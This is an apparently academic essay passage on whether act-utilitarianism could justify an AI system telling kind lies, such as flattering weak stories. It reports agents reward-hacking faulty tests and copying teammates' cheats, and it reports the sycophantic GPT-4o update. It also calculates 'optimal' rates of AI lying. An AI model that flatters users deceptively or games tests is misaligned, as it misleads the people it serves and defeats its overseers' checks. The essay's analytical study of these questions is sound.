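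C is easy to miscalculate even when the total harm is known. Dividing the total by the number of liars gives each lie an equal share, but Parfit and Kagan both rejected this way of counting. Suppose five people join a rescue that needs only four and saves 25 lives. Equal shares would credit the fifth person with saving five lives, which would justify him in joining even if he could have saved someone else on his own. For an act-utilitarian, C must be the expected difference one more lie makes. That may be nothing if the magazines have already closed, or more than an equal share if they are getting more crowded. Glover's fractions are reliable only where taking one bean does about as much harm as taking any other.

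### Whether others will follow the example

A lie may also do harm by encouraging other people to lie. Williams, in his half of Smart and Williams, thought that this effect can change a utilitarian's calculation only if somebody is confused. Suppose an act would be best except that other people will copy it with bad results. If their circumstances were the same in every relevant way, copying the act would also be best. Since it is not, their circumstances must differ, and they must have failed to see the difference.

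A hospital's AI system might falsely tell a dying man that his estranged son had asked about him, and do only good. A shop might hear of this and let its own system tell customers comforting lies about their purchases. The shop would have misread the precedent, but its mistake would still harm its customers. Williams accepted that such effects are real and that a utilitarian must count them. He asked only for a realistic estimate of who would hear of the act and how it would influence them, which depends partly on the status of the person who did it. In one of his examples, a man can save nineteen prisoners by shooting a twentieth, and Williams found it hard to imagine who might follow that example.

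A chatbot's kind lies can spread without anyone copying them, because the same system talks to millions of people and may tell many of them similar lies. An act-utilitarian who considers only the force of example could conclude that these lies are less likely to spread than a famous critic's, since false praise in a private conversation is heard by nobody else and sets hardly any precedent.

People often object to an exception by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover found the question unhelpful because "the same" is unclear. It could mean lying freely, lying only to stop a killer, or lying only to keep personal matters private, and each would have different results. The phrase can be more definite for an AI model, because it can refer to whatever the model would do in all its other conversations, and researchers can find out much of that by testing the model.

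### Why copies are not independent speakers

Copies of one model share the same training, so two beginners who submit similar weak stories with similar requests will tend to get similar answers. Human critics usually decide separately whether to flatter beginners, so one critic's lie is little reason to expect another critic to lie.

Sidgwick thought that a liar in a society of enlightened utilitarians could not claim a personal exception, since "persons similarly conditioned" would make the same choice. He was writing about people, so applying his argument to AI systems is an inference. But copies of one model are more similarly conditioned than any group of people could be. If one copy concludes that its lie will do no harm because such lies are rare, the others can reason the same way, and if they all act on that reasoning, such lies will no longer be rare.

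The inference has limits because models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get different answers. Small differences between stories may also lead a model to lie to one writer and be honest with another. A company could test its model and find that the model lied in only a few conversations out of a million, and that rate would matter more than how alike the copies were.

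A strict act-utilitarian will add that one copy's lie does not cause the others to lie. If the act being judged is the lie to this writer, the other copies' replies are part of the circumstances, and only the difference the lie makes to those circumstances counts. The likeness between copies still matters because it gives the speaker reason to expect many other lies, which may make the next one more harmful. If the company is the one choosing, a single act, such as training the model to be kind at the expense of the truth, may produce the whole practice, and the damage from all the lies then counts directly against that act.

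### An experiment with cheating

Copies may also imitate each other when they can see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools). The experiments concerned cheating on programming problems, not lying. In the main design, each problem had a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents had instructions not to get around the tests and to report any task they could not complete. They cheated if they made the faulty test pass, for example by writing a program that recognized the test and returned the expected answer.

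Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and 7% of its agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier work. Of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Marking a cheat as rejected gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

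These figures are a poor guide to how kind lies would spread among chatbots, because a chatbot in one user's conversation normally can't see another user's. Vaid's results suggest that this separation matters. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. But when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, close to the rate without exposure.

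Another result is more relevant to separate conversations. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 cases for agents in teams that had no such sentence and nothing in the shared record. A company could therefore change how all the copies behave by putting one badly chosen sentence into the instructions for every conversation, even if no copy sees what another has done.

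Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, did not show the effect. It followed the rule in every case and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how misconduct spreads than of how often it begins.

### Smart's calculation

When copies try to account for each other's choices, their reasoning becomes circular. If the others are going to lie, one more lie may do harm, so each copy should be honest. But if they are all honest for this reason, a single lie would do good. Smart noticed the same problem in a society of act-utilitarians and used game theory to solve it.

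Smart's example, which he took from the philosopher Richard Brandt, is set in wartime England. The government asks people to heat their homes to no more than 50°F to save fuel. A Frenchman living there reasons that nearly everyone will comply, so he can keep his own home at 70°F without doing harm. Smart agreed that the Frenchman ought to do this if he could keep it secret. But the Frenchman is relying on his neighbours not being utilitarians like him. If they were, each would need to know what the others were going to do before deciding what to do himself.

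Smart proposed that each person should give himself the same small chance of disobeying, perhaps by throwing dice and disobeying only after several sixes in a row. The best chance is the one that gives the community the highest expected total. The same method works for lies. Let m speakers each lie with probability q, let each lie gain a units of welfare, and let n lies together do damage f(n). If pₙ is the probability that exactly n speakers lie, the expected total is

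V = Σ pₙ(na − f(n))

Suppose a system could tell one lie in each of a million conversations, and each lie gains 1 unit. Suppose also that n lies do 0.00001n² units of damage in total, so that damage grows faster than the number of lies, as it might when each extra story lengthens the queue for everybody. A single lie then gains almost the whole unit, since it does only 0.00001 units of damage. A million lies gain 1 million units but do 10 million units of damage, a net loss of 9 million.

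With so many speakers, the number of lies will be very close to 1,000,000q, and the total is approximately

V ≈ 1,000,000q − 10,000,000q²

The total is highest where its slope, 1,000,000 − 20,000,000q, is zero, which gives q = 0.05. About 50,000 speakers then lie. Their lies gain 50,000 units and do 25,000 units of damage, leaving a total of about 25,000. The last column below shows the result if the damage is ten times larger than the speakers think.

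| Chance of lying (q) | Expected lies | Total welfare | Total if damage is ten times larger |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.005 | 5,000 | +4,750 | +2,500 |
| 0.05 | 50,000 | +25,000 | −200,000 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 0 | −900,000 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | −9,000,000 | −99,000,000 |

The model also shows why dividing the damage equally among the liars is a mistake. At 50,000 lies, an equal share of the damage is 0.5 units per lie, which makes another lie look worthwhile. But one more lie would add about 1 unit of damage, which cancels its gain. Speakers who used the equal share would continue until there were 100,000 lies, and by then the practice as a whole would have done no net good.

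The gain at the best value of q is only 0.025 units per conversation, and an error about the damage can easily eliminate it. Suppose the speakers know only that the damage constant is 0.000001, 0.00001 or 0.0001, and think the three equally likely. They should then use the average, 0.000037, which lowers the best q to about 0.0135 and the expected total to about 6,800. If they could learn the true constant before choosing q, the expected total would be 92,500, so not knowing it loses them more than nine-tenths of the gain they could have expected from lying.

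Smart did not expect anyone to use the method much. He thought q would usually be so near zero that an act-utilitarian would obey the rule, and that the trouble of calculating q could be a reason to obey anyway. He offered the calculation for its theoretical interest, as it shows that even a society of only act-utilitarians need not settle on perfect honesty.

Copies of a model could apply Smart's solution more easily than people could. Smart worried about how separate people would all choose the same q, and he relied on their ability to coordinate without rules, like two parachutists who both head for the only bridge on the map. A company can set q for every copy through training, and a computer can easily replace the dice.

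Smart's calculation gives each act the same gain, but a company would have no reason to choose its lies at random if some did much more good than others. Suppose the gains from lying range evenly from 0 to 2 units, so the average is still 1, and the damage constant is 0.00001. If the system could recognize the most beneficial lies and tell only those, the best policy would be to lie in about 9% of conversations, for a total of about 91,000 instead of 25,000. This is the most favourable case for lying at scale, since it assumes the system can tell a lie worth 1.9 units from one worth 1.7.

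### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything, and OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. The company said the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI explained that it had made several changes at once, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial alone, but the company thought that together they might have caused the model's flattery. Users who tried the new version before its full release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process, and it went ahead with the release.

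Each flattering answer may have pleased the person who received it and done little harm. The problem became obvious once the same tendency appeared in a vast number of conversations. Judging replies one at a time, as users do when they rate them, would understate the damage. The episode also shows an advantage of having one system instead of many independent speakers. One decision changed how ChatGPT talked to everyone and another changed it back, whereas a million flattering human critics could not all be corrected in a week.

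The update was not necessarily a case of lying, because OpenAI's training signal rewarded answers that users liked, whether true or false, and did not favour falsehoods for their effect on users' beliefs. The model may sometimes have praised an idea it knew was bad, but it may also have become less able to judge the idea, or offered encouragement without asserting anything false. An act-utilitarian would count the harm from the false beliefs in each case, but only the first resembles the kind lie to the writer.

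Later experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues showed that the wider problem continued after the update was withdrawn. Users like flattery, so a company that trains its model on what they like can expect some pressure towards flattery, even if the company doesn't want it.

Evidence about the effect on a whole population is less one-sided. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found that people's choices converged less when the AI was more flattering. A flattering AI tends to confirm what each person already thinks, so its users make different mistakes. That would reduce any harm from everyone making the same mistake, such as rushing into one bad investment. It would not help the magazines, because writers who believe in very different bad stories still send them to the same editors.

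## Whether people can believe a speaker known to lie for their benefit

A writer who knows that an AI system tells kind lies can doubt its praise without ever having caught it lying. If it calls her story excellent, she may give that little weight, even if it is true. B, the direct gain from the lie over the best honest option, could then disappear, even before counting the costs. The philosopher D. H. Hodgson thought that act-utilitarians faced a much deeper difficulty. In *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967), he argued that if everyone were a rational act-utilitarian, and knew that everyone else was too, nobody would have a reason to tell the truth or to believe what other people said.

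### Hodgson's stalemate

Suppose a traveller asks an act-utilitarian which bus goes to the hospital. He wants her to get there, but telling her the truth will help only if she believes him. She has no reason to believe him unless she thinks he will tell the truth, and he has no reason to tell it unless he thinks she expects him to. Each knows the other is reasoning this way, and neither can decide before the other does.

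Hodgson made the same argument about promises. In Piper's reconstruction (*Utility, Publicity and Manipulation*, 1978), people will expect a promise to be kept only if keeping it has the best consequences, and keeping it will have the best consequences only if they expect it. Both conditions hold in a society where everyone tells the truth and is believed, but they also hold in one where nobody listens to anybody. Hodgson argued that act-utilitarians could not get from the second society to the first by reasoning.

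The problem in this argument is that nobody has a sufficient reason to be truthful, even though nobody wants to lie. *Summary* (2015), a teaching handout on Peter Singer's reply to Hodgson, notes that the argument would at most give people a reason not to believe act-utilitarianism, or not always to live by it, rather than show that the theory is false.

### Lewis's two buttons

David Lewis answered Hodgson in *Utilitarianism and Truthfulness* (1972). He imagined two rational act-utilitarians in separate rooms, each with a red button and a green one. They get the best result only if both press the same colour. Suppose one has pressed red and can send the other a message saying which button it was.

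Let q be the probability that the receiver presses whichever button the message names. A true message then succeeds with probability q, and a false one with probability 1 − q. If q is 0.5, the sender has no reason to prefer the truth, which is Hodgson's stalemate. If q is 0.6, a true message is more likely to succeed, and a receiver who realizes this should press the named button every time. A slight expectation of truthfulness is therefore enough to make the receiver confident that the message is true.

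Hodgson could reply that his utilitarians have no such expectation. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, Lewis thought Hodgson had mistakenly and tacitly assumed that these utilitarians could reason only from the premises he stated in describing the case. People who know a great deal may also know that they are both truthful whenever it is best to give the other person true beliefs. Lewis added that premise, which is consistent with the rest of the example. The sender then tells the truth because the receiver will believe it, the receiver believes it because the sender will tell the truth, and both do what act-utilitarianism requires.

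Lewis did not derive truthfulness from act-utilitarianism alone. Two people who always named the wrong button, and always allowed for it, would do just as well as two who told the truth. Something outside the theory has to explain why people expect the truth rather than its reverse. Allan Gibbard discussed two act-utilitarians who had agreed to play tennis, and supposed that their society had a history of keeping such agreements. He also thought that people who had just converted to act-utilitarianism would sometimes keep an agreement to teach others what to expect.

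Piper objected that Lewis and Gibbard had assumed what Hodgson denied, that act-utilitarians could ever establish such practices. Without them, the two players have no more reason to go to the courts or stay at home than to walk the dog or do a headstand, so their choice is not limited to the first two. In the later book *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper considers John Rawls's suggestion that people could remember rules such as truth-telling from an earlier, non-utilitarian society. Piper asks how they could publicly adopt those rules if they first had to make an agreement.

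This objection matters for a society that begins with no expectations, but no actual speaker addresses such a society. People who consult a chatbot have spent their lives among speakers who mostly tell the truth, so they expect the same of the chatbot.

Expectations can also change with experience. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, found that Hodgson had overlooked this in a related argument about Rex, an act-utilitarian dictator who wants to deter crime. If everyone knows which possible offence will be the last, punishing it would deter nobody, so Rex will not punish it. Punishing the second-to-last offence then cannot make anyone expect punishment for the last, so Rex will not punish that one either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier offence. Regan pointed out that this argument works only if nothing Rex does can change what people expect. In the same way,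 if hearers learn from experience, an honest answer today makes them more likely to believe one tomorrow, and an act-utilitarian can count that in its favour.

### Singer and Mackie

Singer argued that a speaker has a reason to prefer the truth even when the hearer is equally likely to believe or disbelieve it, because there are usually many ways for a statement to be false and only one for it to be true. Suppose a traveller needs to get to the hospital, and only one of the ten buses from her stop goes there. If she has a 50% chance of believing what she hears, the truth gets her there half the time. A lie gets her there only if she disbelieves it and then picks the right bus from the other nine by chance, a probability of 0.5 × 1/9, or about 6%.

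With ten buses, telling the truth is better whenever she is more than 10% likely to take the bus named. Hodgson could still say that she will ignore the answer and choose at random. She would then take the named bus exactly 10% of the time, and the stalemate would return. But even a slight tendency to follow the answer would end the stalemate. One objection in the handout is that some questions have only two answers, such as whether there is a late train on Monday evenings. The speaker then needs q to be above one half, as with the buttons.

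Singer's weakest reply is that it is hard to imagine a perfect act-utilitarian ever having a reason to lie, since such a person would not be selfish or malicious. The handout's counterexample is "you look lovely in that hat". Singer might say that a perfect act-utilitarian would not care about looking lovely, but the handout's answer is that people must have some preferences of their own, or the theory would give them nothing to do. Piper makes the more general point that benevolence is itself a motive for lying.

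J. L. Mackie claimed less in *The Disutility of Act-Utilitarianism* (1973). His abstract says that simple examples in the style of game theory show that act-utilitarians can cooperate, and that the theory "allows an approximation to truth-telling". He thought act-utilitarians would have only limited use for promises, because people normally use promises to reach compromises between different purposes, and act-utilitarians all share the same purpose.

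Regan thought that some of what Mackie and Smart recommended to act-utilitarians was sensible but fitted his own "co-operative utilitarianism" rather than act-utilitarianism. In his theory, each person first identifies who else is willing to cooperate and then does his part in the best plan for that group. An act-utilitarian asks only what is best given how the others will behave.

### When a false belief would serve the hearer better

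The people with the buttons never have a reason to deceive each other, because a true belief always leads to the best result. Lewis's added premise covers only cases like theirs. A critic who thinks the writer would be better off believing her weak story is excellent can accept the premise and still lie to her. If she knows he is an act-utilitarian, she can infer from his praise only that the story is excellent or that he thinks it best for her to believe it is.

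Piper imagines an act-utilitarian who tells a close friend about his convictions and then advises him to do something. The friend will not doubt that the advice is meant to do some good. But he cannot tell whether the act-utilitarian wants him to follow it or gave it to get him to do something else. The doubt is worst when the friend disagrees with the advice, and Piper thinks it can reasonably spread to everything the act-utilitarian tells him.

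A hearer with this doubt can discount what the speaker says according to how often she thinks he lies in cases like hers, rather than ignore him completely.

### The hearer's discount

Suppose that 30% of the stories people submit are good. The AI system can tell which they are. It praises all of them, and it also praises a share r of the rest. By Bayes' rule, a praised story is good with probability

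0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7r)

If r is 0, praise proves that a story is good. If r is 1, a writer learns nothing from praise and should still think her story has a 30% chance of being good.

The benefit of a lie falls as this probability falls. In the original example, false praise was worth 4 units to the writer and tactful criticism was worth 3. Suppose that praise is worth 4 units only to someone who fully believes it, and proportionately less to someone with doubts. B is then 4 times the writer's degree of belief, minus 3. The last column of the table shows the total benefit of praise and criticism over 100 stories when every writer knows r, leaving out exposure and all other harms.

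| Share of weak stories praised (r) | Chance that a praised story is good | B for one more lie | Total welfare per 100 stories |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | +1.00 | 330 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | +0.24 | 309 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | −1.15 | 225 |
| 1 | 0.30 | −1.80 | 120 |

B reaches zero when r is one in seven. If writers think the system flatters more often than that, a lie helps its hearer less than tactful criticism would, even if nobody exposes it and it leads to no bad decisions.

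The total falls from the first lie, although B is still positive. When r is 0.1, the system praises 30 good stories and 7 weak ones. Each of the 37 writers gets about 3.24 units from the praise, or 120 altogether. If the system had praised only the good stories, those 30 writers would have had 4 units each, which is also 120 altogether. The lies have therefore moved some of the pleasure of praise from the writers of good stories to the writers of weak ones without adding any, and the seven deceived writers have also missed criticism worth 3 units each.

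An act-utilitarian considering a single lie can miss this loss, because one more lie will hardly change what anyone thinks r is. Any harm that small change does to other writers belongs in C. But a company that sets r for its model has to count the whole loss.

These results depend on pleasure rising in proportion to belief. If a writer who thinks her story is probably weak can enjoy praise almost as much as one who is sure it is good, spreading the praise more widely might increase total pleasure.

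### What hearers think the policy is

A hearer discounts praise according to her own estimate of r, which may be far from the true value. If she is sure that the system never flatters anyone, a lie to her gains the full unit, however often the system lies to other people. If she thinks it flatters half the writers of weak stories, honest praise for a good story loses more than half its value to her, even if the system has never lied. To estimate B, the speaker therefore has to predict her estimate of r as well as her reaction to the words.

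She may also think that r is higher for people like her. Piper notes that a community that knows someone is a utilitarian can infer when he will secretly make an exception to its rules. Similarly, a nervous beginner who knows that the system lies out of kindness can infer that it lies to nervous beginners. She will then discount its praise more than a confident professional would, even though a critic might have thought that a kind lie would help her more than anyone else.

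Companies that develop AI models publish documents describing how those models are meant to behave, so hearers can find out whether a model is allowed to lie to them. Regan imagined Rex publishing a similar statement, in which he announces that he is an act-utilitarian, explains that he will punish offences because people's expectations can change, and ends with "Be warned". Publicity helps Rex because a threat works better when people believe it. But if a company announced that its model might praise weak work out of kindness, people would trust the praise less, much as a warning lowered people's trust in the vehicle displays.

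The company could promise honesty and train the model to tell kind lies anyway. Writers who trusted the promise would believe the model's praise, but the company would be lying to all of them, and the discovery of a single kind lie could reveal that. If the company published nothing about lying, users would have to guess whether the model lies, and the company would have to guess what they believed. Even a clear statement might have little effect on users' beliefs, because many people never read what companies publish about their models.

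### Praise that people discount too little

The calculation assumes that hearers discount praise as much as they should. Sidgwick's example of jurymen swayed by an advocate suggests that they may not.

In the short-story example, though, kind lies increase total welfare only if writers who know the policy discount praise by less than a quarter of what they should. Each lie adds 1 unit to the total if writers do not discount praise at all and takes away 3 if they discount it fully, and the effect changes in proportion between these extremes. At r = 0.5, for instance, praise should leave a writer 46% confident that her story is good, but the practice does good overall only if praise leaves her more than 87% confident.

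Sidgwick did not measure how far jurymen are taken in, and the writer is easier to deceive than they are. She hears only praise and wants it to be true, whereas jurymen hear a second advocate argue the opposite case and have no stake in the verdict. The experiments in which people failed to recognize flattery also suggest that many would discount it too little, though the researchers had not told the participants that the system might flatter them for their own good.

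## How well AI systems can predict the effects of a lie

*Towards Machine Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2005) describes Jeremy, a program named after Jeremy Bentham that applied act-utilitarianism to its users' decisions. For each possible action, the user listed the people it would affect and estimated how pleasant or unpleasant the result would be for each person, and how likely it was. Jeremy scored pleasure from −2 to 2 and likelihood as 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, multiplied the two scores for each person, and recommended the action with the highest total.

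Suppose a critic had used Jeremy to decide whether to call the weak story excellent. If he judged the praise very pleasant for the writer and very likely to please her, it would score 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. But twenty editors would then have to read the story. Even with the smallest displeasure Jeremy could record (−1) and the smallest likelihood (0.2), their wasted minutes would subtract 20 × 1 × 0.2 = 4, outweighing the writer's delight. The critic also could not enter a one-in-a-million risk of scandal, because it falls below the 0.2 minimum.

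Finer scales would fix those faults, but the larger problem is that the user supplied all of Jeremy's predictions. An AI system deciding whether to lie would have to make its own, and the terms of the test require different kinds of prediction.

| Term | What the speaker has to predict | Closest existing tests |
|---|---|---|
| B | How the hearer will take the lie, and how she would take the best honest answer | Questions about white lies; forecasts of experiments |
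| S | What she will go on to believe and do | Forecasts of experiments, especially on behaviour |
| p | Whether anyone will find out | Forecasting tournaments; tests of calibration |
| L | How far trust will fall if they do | Forecasts of experiments |
| C | What one more lie adds to the harm from all of them | Apparently none |

### Understanding a white lie

In *TactfulToM*, Liu, Pretty and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models understand white lies. "ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. The researchers modelled their test on an older psychological one in which Helen hopes for a rabbit, gets encyclopedias from her parents, and tells them the books are just what she wanted.

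The researchers wrote 100 stories of this kind and used GPT-4o to expand them into conversations, which people then checked. Characters join and leave the conversations, so they know different things. The liar, and sometimes an accomplice, knows the truth and the reason for the lie. An observer knows only the truth, and the target hears only the lie. About 6,700 questions cover whether a statement was true, why the speaker made it, what each character believes, and who could detect the lie.

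Twelve people who answered a sample of the questions scored above 85% on every type of question. None of the nine models reached 50% when it had to recognize both that a statement was false and that the speaker meant it kindly. DeepSeek-V3 picked the right motive from a list 75% of the time, but stated it correctly in its own words only about 30% of the time. Asked to list everyone who could detect the lie, GPT-4o was right less than 10% of the time.

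These scores are weak evidence about current systems, since the models date from 2024 and early 2025. The test also puts the model in the position of a reader, whereas a speaker who tells a kind lie already knows that it is false and why. The questions about who could detect the lie are more useful, because a speaker estimating p has to consider who else holds the relevant information. But no question covers how much better the target feels or what she does next, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can estimate B or S.

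### Predicting what people will feel and do

Forecasts of experiments come closer, because researchers can compare them with what people did. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 American survey experiments with 469 measured effects. They had GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample of Americans would respond in each condition, and took the difference between conditions as its predicted effect. The predictions were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants. In an earlier working paper on nearly the same experiments, the correlation between GPT-4's predictions and the measured effects was 0.85.

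However, GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects. That would not matter to someone choosing the most promising of several messages, but whether a lie passes the test depends on how large its effects are. Suppose B is really 1, S is 0.84, and the other costs come to 0.3. The lie fails by 0.14. A speaker who doubled both B and S but got the other costs right would think it passed by 0.02.

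Newer models are better at predicting the size of an effect. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans that economists had registered for their studies, and compared the forecasts with results that became public after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for guessing the average effect from the other papers. Vivalt also asked the models for ranges that had an 80% chance of containing the result. Five of the six models gave ranges that contained it between 75% and 83% of the time, and errors were generally larger when the ranges were wider. The width of a model's range therefore gives some warning of which effects it will predict badly.

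If a company compared false praise with tactful criticism on thousands of beginners, a current model could perhaps forecast the average difference fairly well. That average would be enough for Smart's rational agent, provided that it covered people like the hearer. But the economists' plans described the participants, treatment and outcome in detail, and Vivalt found that forecasts tended to be better when the plans were longer. A chatbot may have only one story and a sentence asking whether it is good.

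S is probably harder to predict than B, because S depends on actions. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found only a weak relation between how closely simulated answers resembled real ones and how accurately they predicted a treatment's effect. The mismatch was larger for behaviour, where models seemed to extrapolate from people's attitudes. A system might convincingly imitate a delighted beginner and still be wrong about whether she will send the story out.

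### Forecasting whether anyone will find out

AI systems now forecast public events about as well as the best people do. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records at prediction. The comparison extrapolates from human forecasts made in 2024. In a direct contest that summer, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points.

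Many of these questions concern events that traders are betting on. *The copier line* found that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A chatbot predicting whether a particular writer will learn that it flattered her would have no market price or news coverage to draw on.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 questions from a prediction market, without access to market prices or the web. It measured the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. On events after their training data ended, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. A forecaster who ignored the questions and always gave the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored about 0.216. Newer Claude versions did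 no better than older ones, although stronger models have since overtaken all four.

The Claude models also tended to be wrong about the same events, with an average correlation of 0.75 between their errors. For a chatbot, this matters more than the scores. If a thousand human critics misjudge the risk of telling a kind lie, some will be too bold and others too cautious, whereas most of a thousand copies of one model will probably err in the same direction.

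A speaker also needs to predict how likely exposure becomes if they lie, compared with what would happen if they answered honestly. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts told him that the systems had improved but were probably still behind the top human forecasters. Causal questions are harder to check because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. To get around this, the institute is using a strategy game called Freeciv, in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on.

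### Calibration and very small probabilities

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Most calibration tests of current models measure how sure a model is of its own answers. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 7 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5, and 9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A human tester had the smallest gap. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6-sol reported about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the easier version of the task. None of the models ever declined to answer.

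Models can be much less accurate when they predict their own success. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of settling each of 87 open mathematical conjectures. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it settled nine. It was better at ranking the conjectures. When one it settled was compared with one it did not, the settled one had received the higher probability about 71% of the time.

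Good ranking would help a speaker choose the safer of two lies, but not decide whether that lie was safe enough to tell. The model in that study had also picked the conjectures itself, just as a speaker picks which lies to tell. Anyone who acts only on the most promising estimates will act on many that look promising only because they are wrong.

None of these results can show whether a model can recognize a one-in-a-million risk. If an event has a true probability of 0.001, a forecaster who says 0.000001 loses only

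(0.001 − 0.000001)² ≈ 0.000001

in expected Brier score compared with one who gives the right figure. The gap between the best and worst Claude models was 9,000 times as large. Yet where public exposure would cost 1 million units of welfare, the mistake turns an expected loss of 1,000 units into an apparent loss of 1. A system could match the best forecasters in the world on elections and wars and still make errors of this size about its own lies.

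### Effects on a whole society

Nobody seems to have tested whether a model can predict what many small lies do to a society. The nearest work is on simulation. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* (2026) describes OASIS, a platform that runs up to a million AI agents on simulated social networks and reproduces herd effects and the spread of information. A researcher could add false praise to such a simulation and count the weak stories that follow. But to check that count, the researcher would have to compare a real society where the same thing had happened with a similar one where it had not.

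*Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* tests predictions about the beliefs of whole populations in 125 countries. GPT and Gemini models were worse at predicting what people believed about each other when their instructions included people's actual willingness to contribute, because they gave it too much weight. A chatbot might make a similar mistake about its own reputation. If it had access to data on how often it actually flattered beginners, it might assume that beginners had a fair idea of this too.

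This study predicts what a population believes at one time, whereas C is a change that one more lie would cause. A company could count its own model's lies, but it would still have to predict how magazines and readers would react.

### Too many futures to add up

Even when every probability is known, there can be too many possible outcomes to add up. In *On the computational complexity of ethics*, Stenseke (2024) studied how much computation ethical theories require as cases grow. Most of the problems he took from consequentialism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics became intractable, meaning that finding an exact answer soon takes more computation than any practical computer can do. If a chatbot sends the writer ten messages and chooses each from ten possible replies, it has 10 billion sequences to compare, even ignoring what she might say, and each additional message multiplies that number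 by ten.

An act-utilitarian can reply that nobody needs the exact answer. Smart asked only for the action with the best expected result given the evidence, and a system can estimate that by simulating a random sample of futures. The number of samples it needs depends on how rare the important events are, not on how many futures are possible. Estimating a 5% chance of private discovery with a typical error of a tenth of its value would take about 2,000 simulated futures, and estimating a one-in-a-million chance of public exposure equally well would take about 100 million. Statisticians can reduce that number by concentrating the simulation on rare events, but they have to know roughly how those events come about. If the simulated people are unlike real ones, a larger sample will make the estimate more precise but won't correct the resulting error.

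### What greater intelligence would not supply

A more intelligent system can infer more from its evidence, but it may still lack evidence that matters. Suppose two beginners send the same story with the same request. One writes for fun, and false praise would do her 1 unit of good. The other is about to leave her job to write, and the same praise would do her 5 units of harm. If the system knows nothing else about them, it has to forecast the same result for both, an average loss of 2 units. It should then be honest with both, although a speaker who knew them could have lied beneficially to the first. The system could, with little effort, ask what the writer plans to do with the story, but she may not have decided yet, and the praise may change her plans.

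The effects of a conversation usually continue long after it ends. A chatbot with a memory might learn about the twenty rejections if the writer came back to discuss them, but not if she gave up or took her next story elsewhere. If the system learned only from users who returned, it would judge the effects of its lies too favourably.

An AI system would also seldom learn which of its lies people had discovered, so it would lack much of the feedback that lets weather forecasters improve when they see the next day's weather. Suppose a system told 1,000 kind lies, the hearers discovered 50 of them, and only one hearer complained. Judging by complaints, the system would estimate the probability of discovery (p) at 0.1% when it was really 5%. With a loss of 10 units for each discovery, it would count 0.01 units of expected harm per lie instead of 0.5. The rule-of-three calculation has the same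 weakness, since it assumes that the speaker hears of every discovery. The problem mostly affects private discoveries, because the company would hear of a public scandal.

Training on users' approval can distort B as well, as OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests. The writer rates an answer while she still believes it. In the original example, the lie was worth 4 units and tactful criticism 3, but some of those 3 units might come later, when she writes a better second draft. If she has received only 1 of them when she rates the answer, B estimated from the ratings will be 3 (4 − 1) instead of 1 (4 − 3). A more capable model trained on the same ratings will predict them better but still reproduce the error.

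Approval training changes what a model says, but the same model might still give an accurate forecast if someone asked it directly what effect the praise would have. The bias is a danger when the system treats the answer that users reward as the answer that benefits them. Ratings collected six months later would be a better guide, though they would come only from people who still remembered the conversation and were willing to reply.

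### Honesty is not evidence of good prediction

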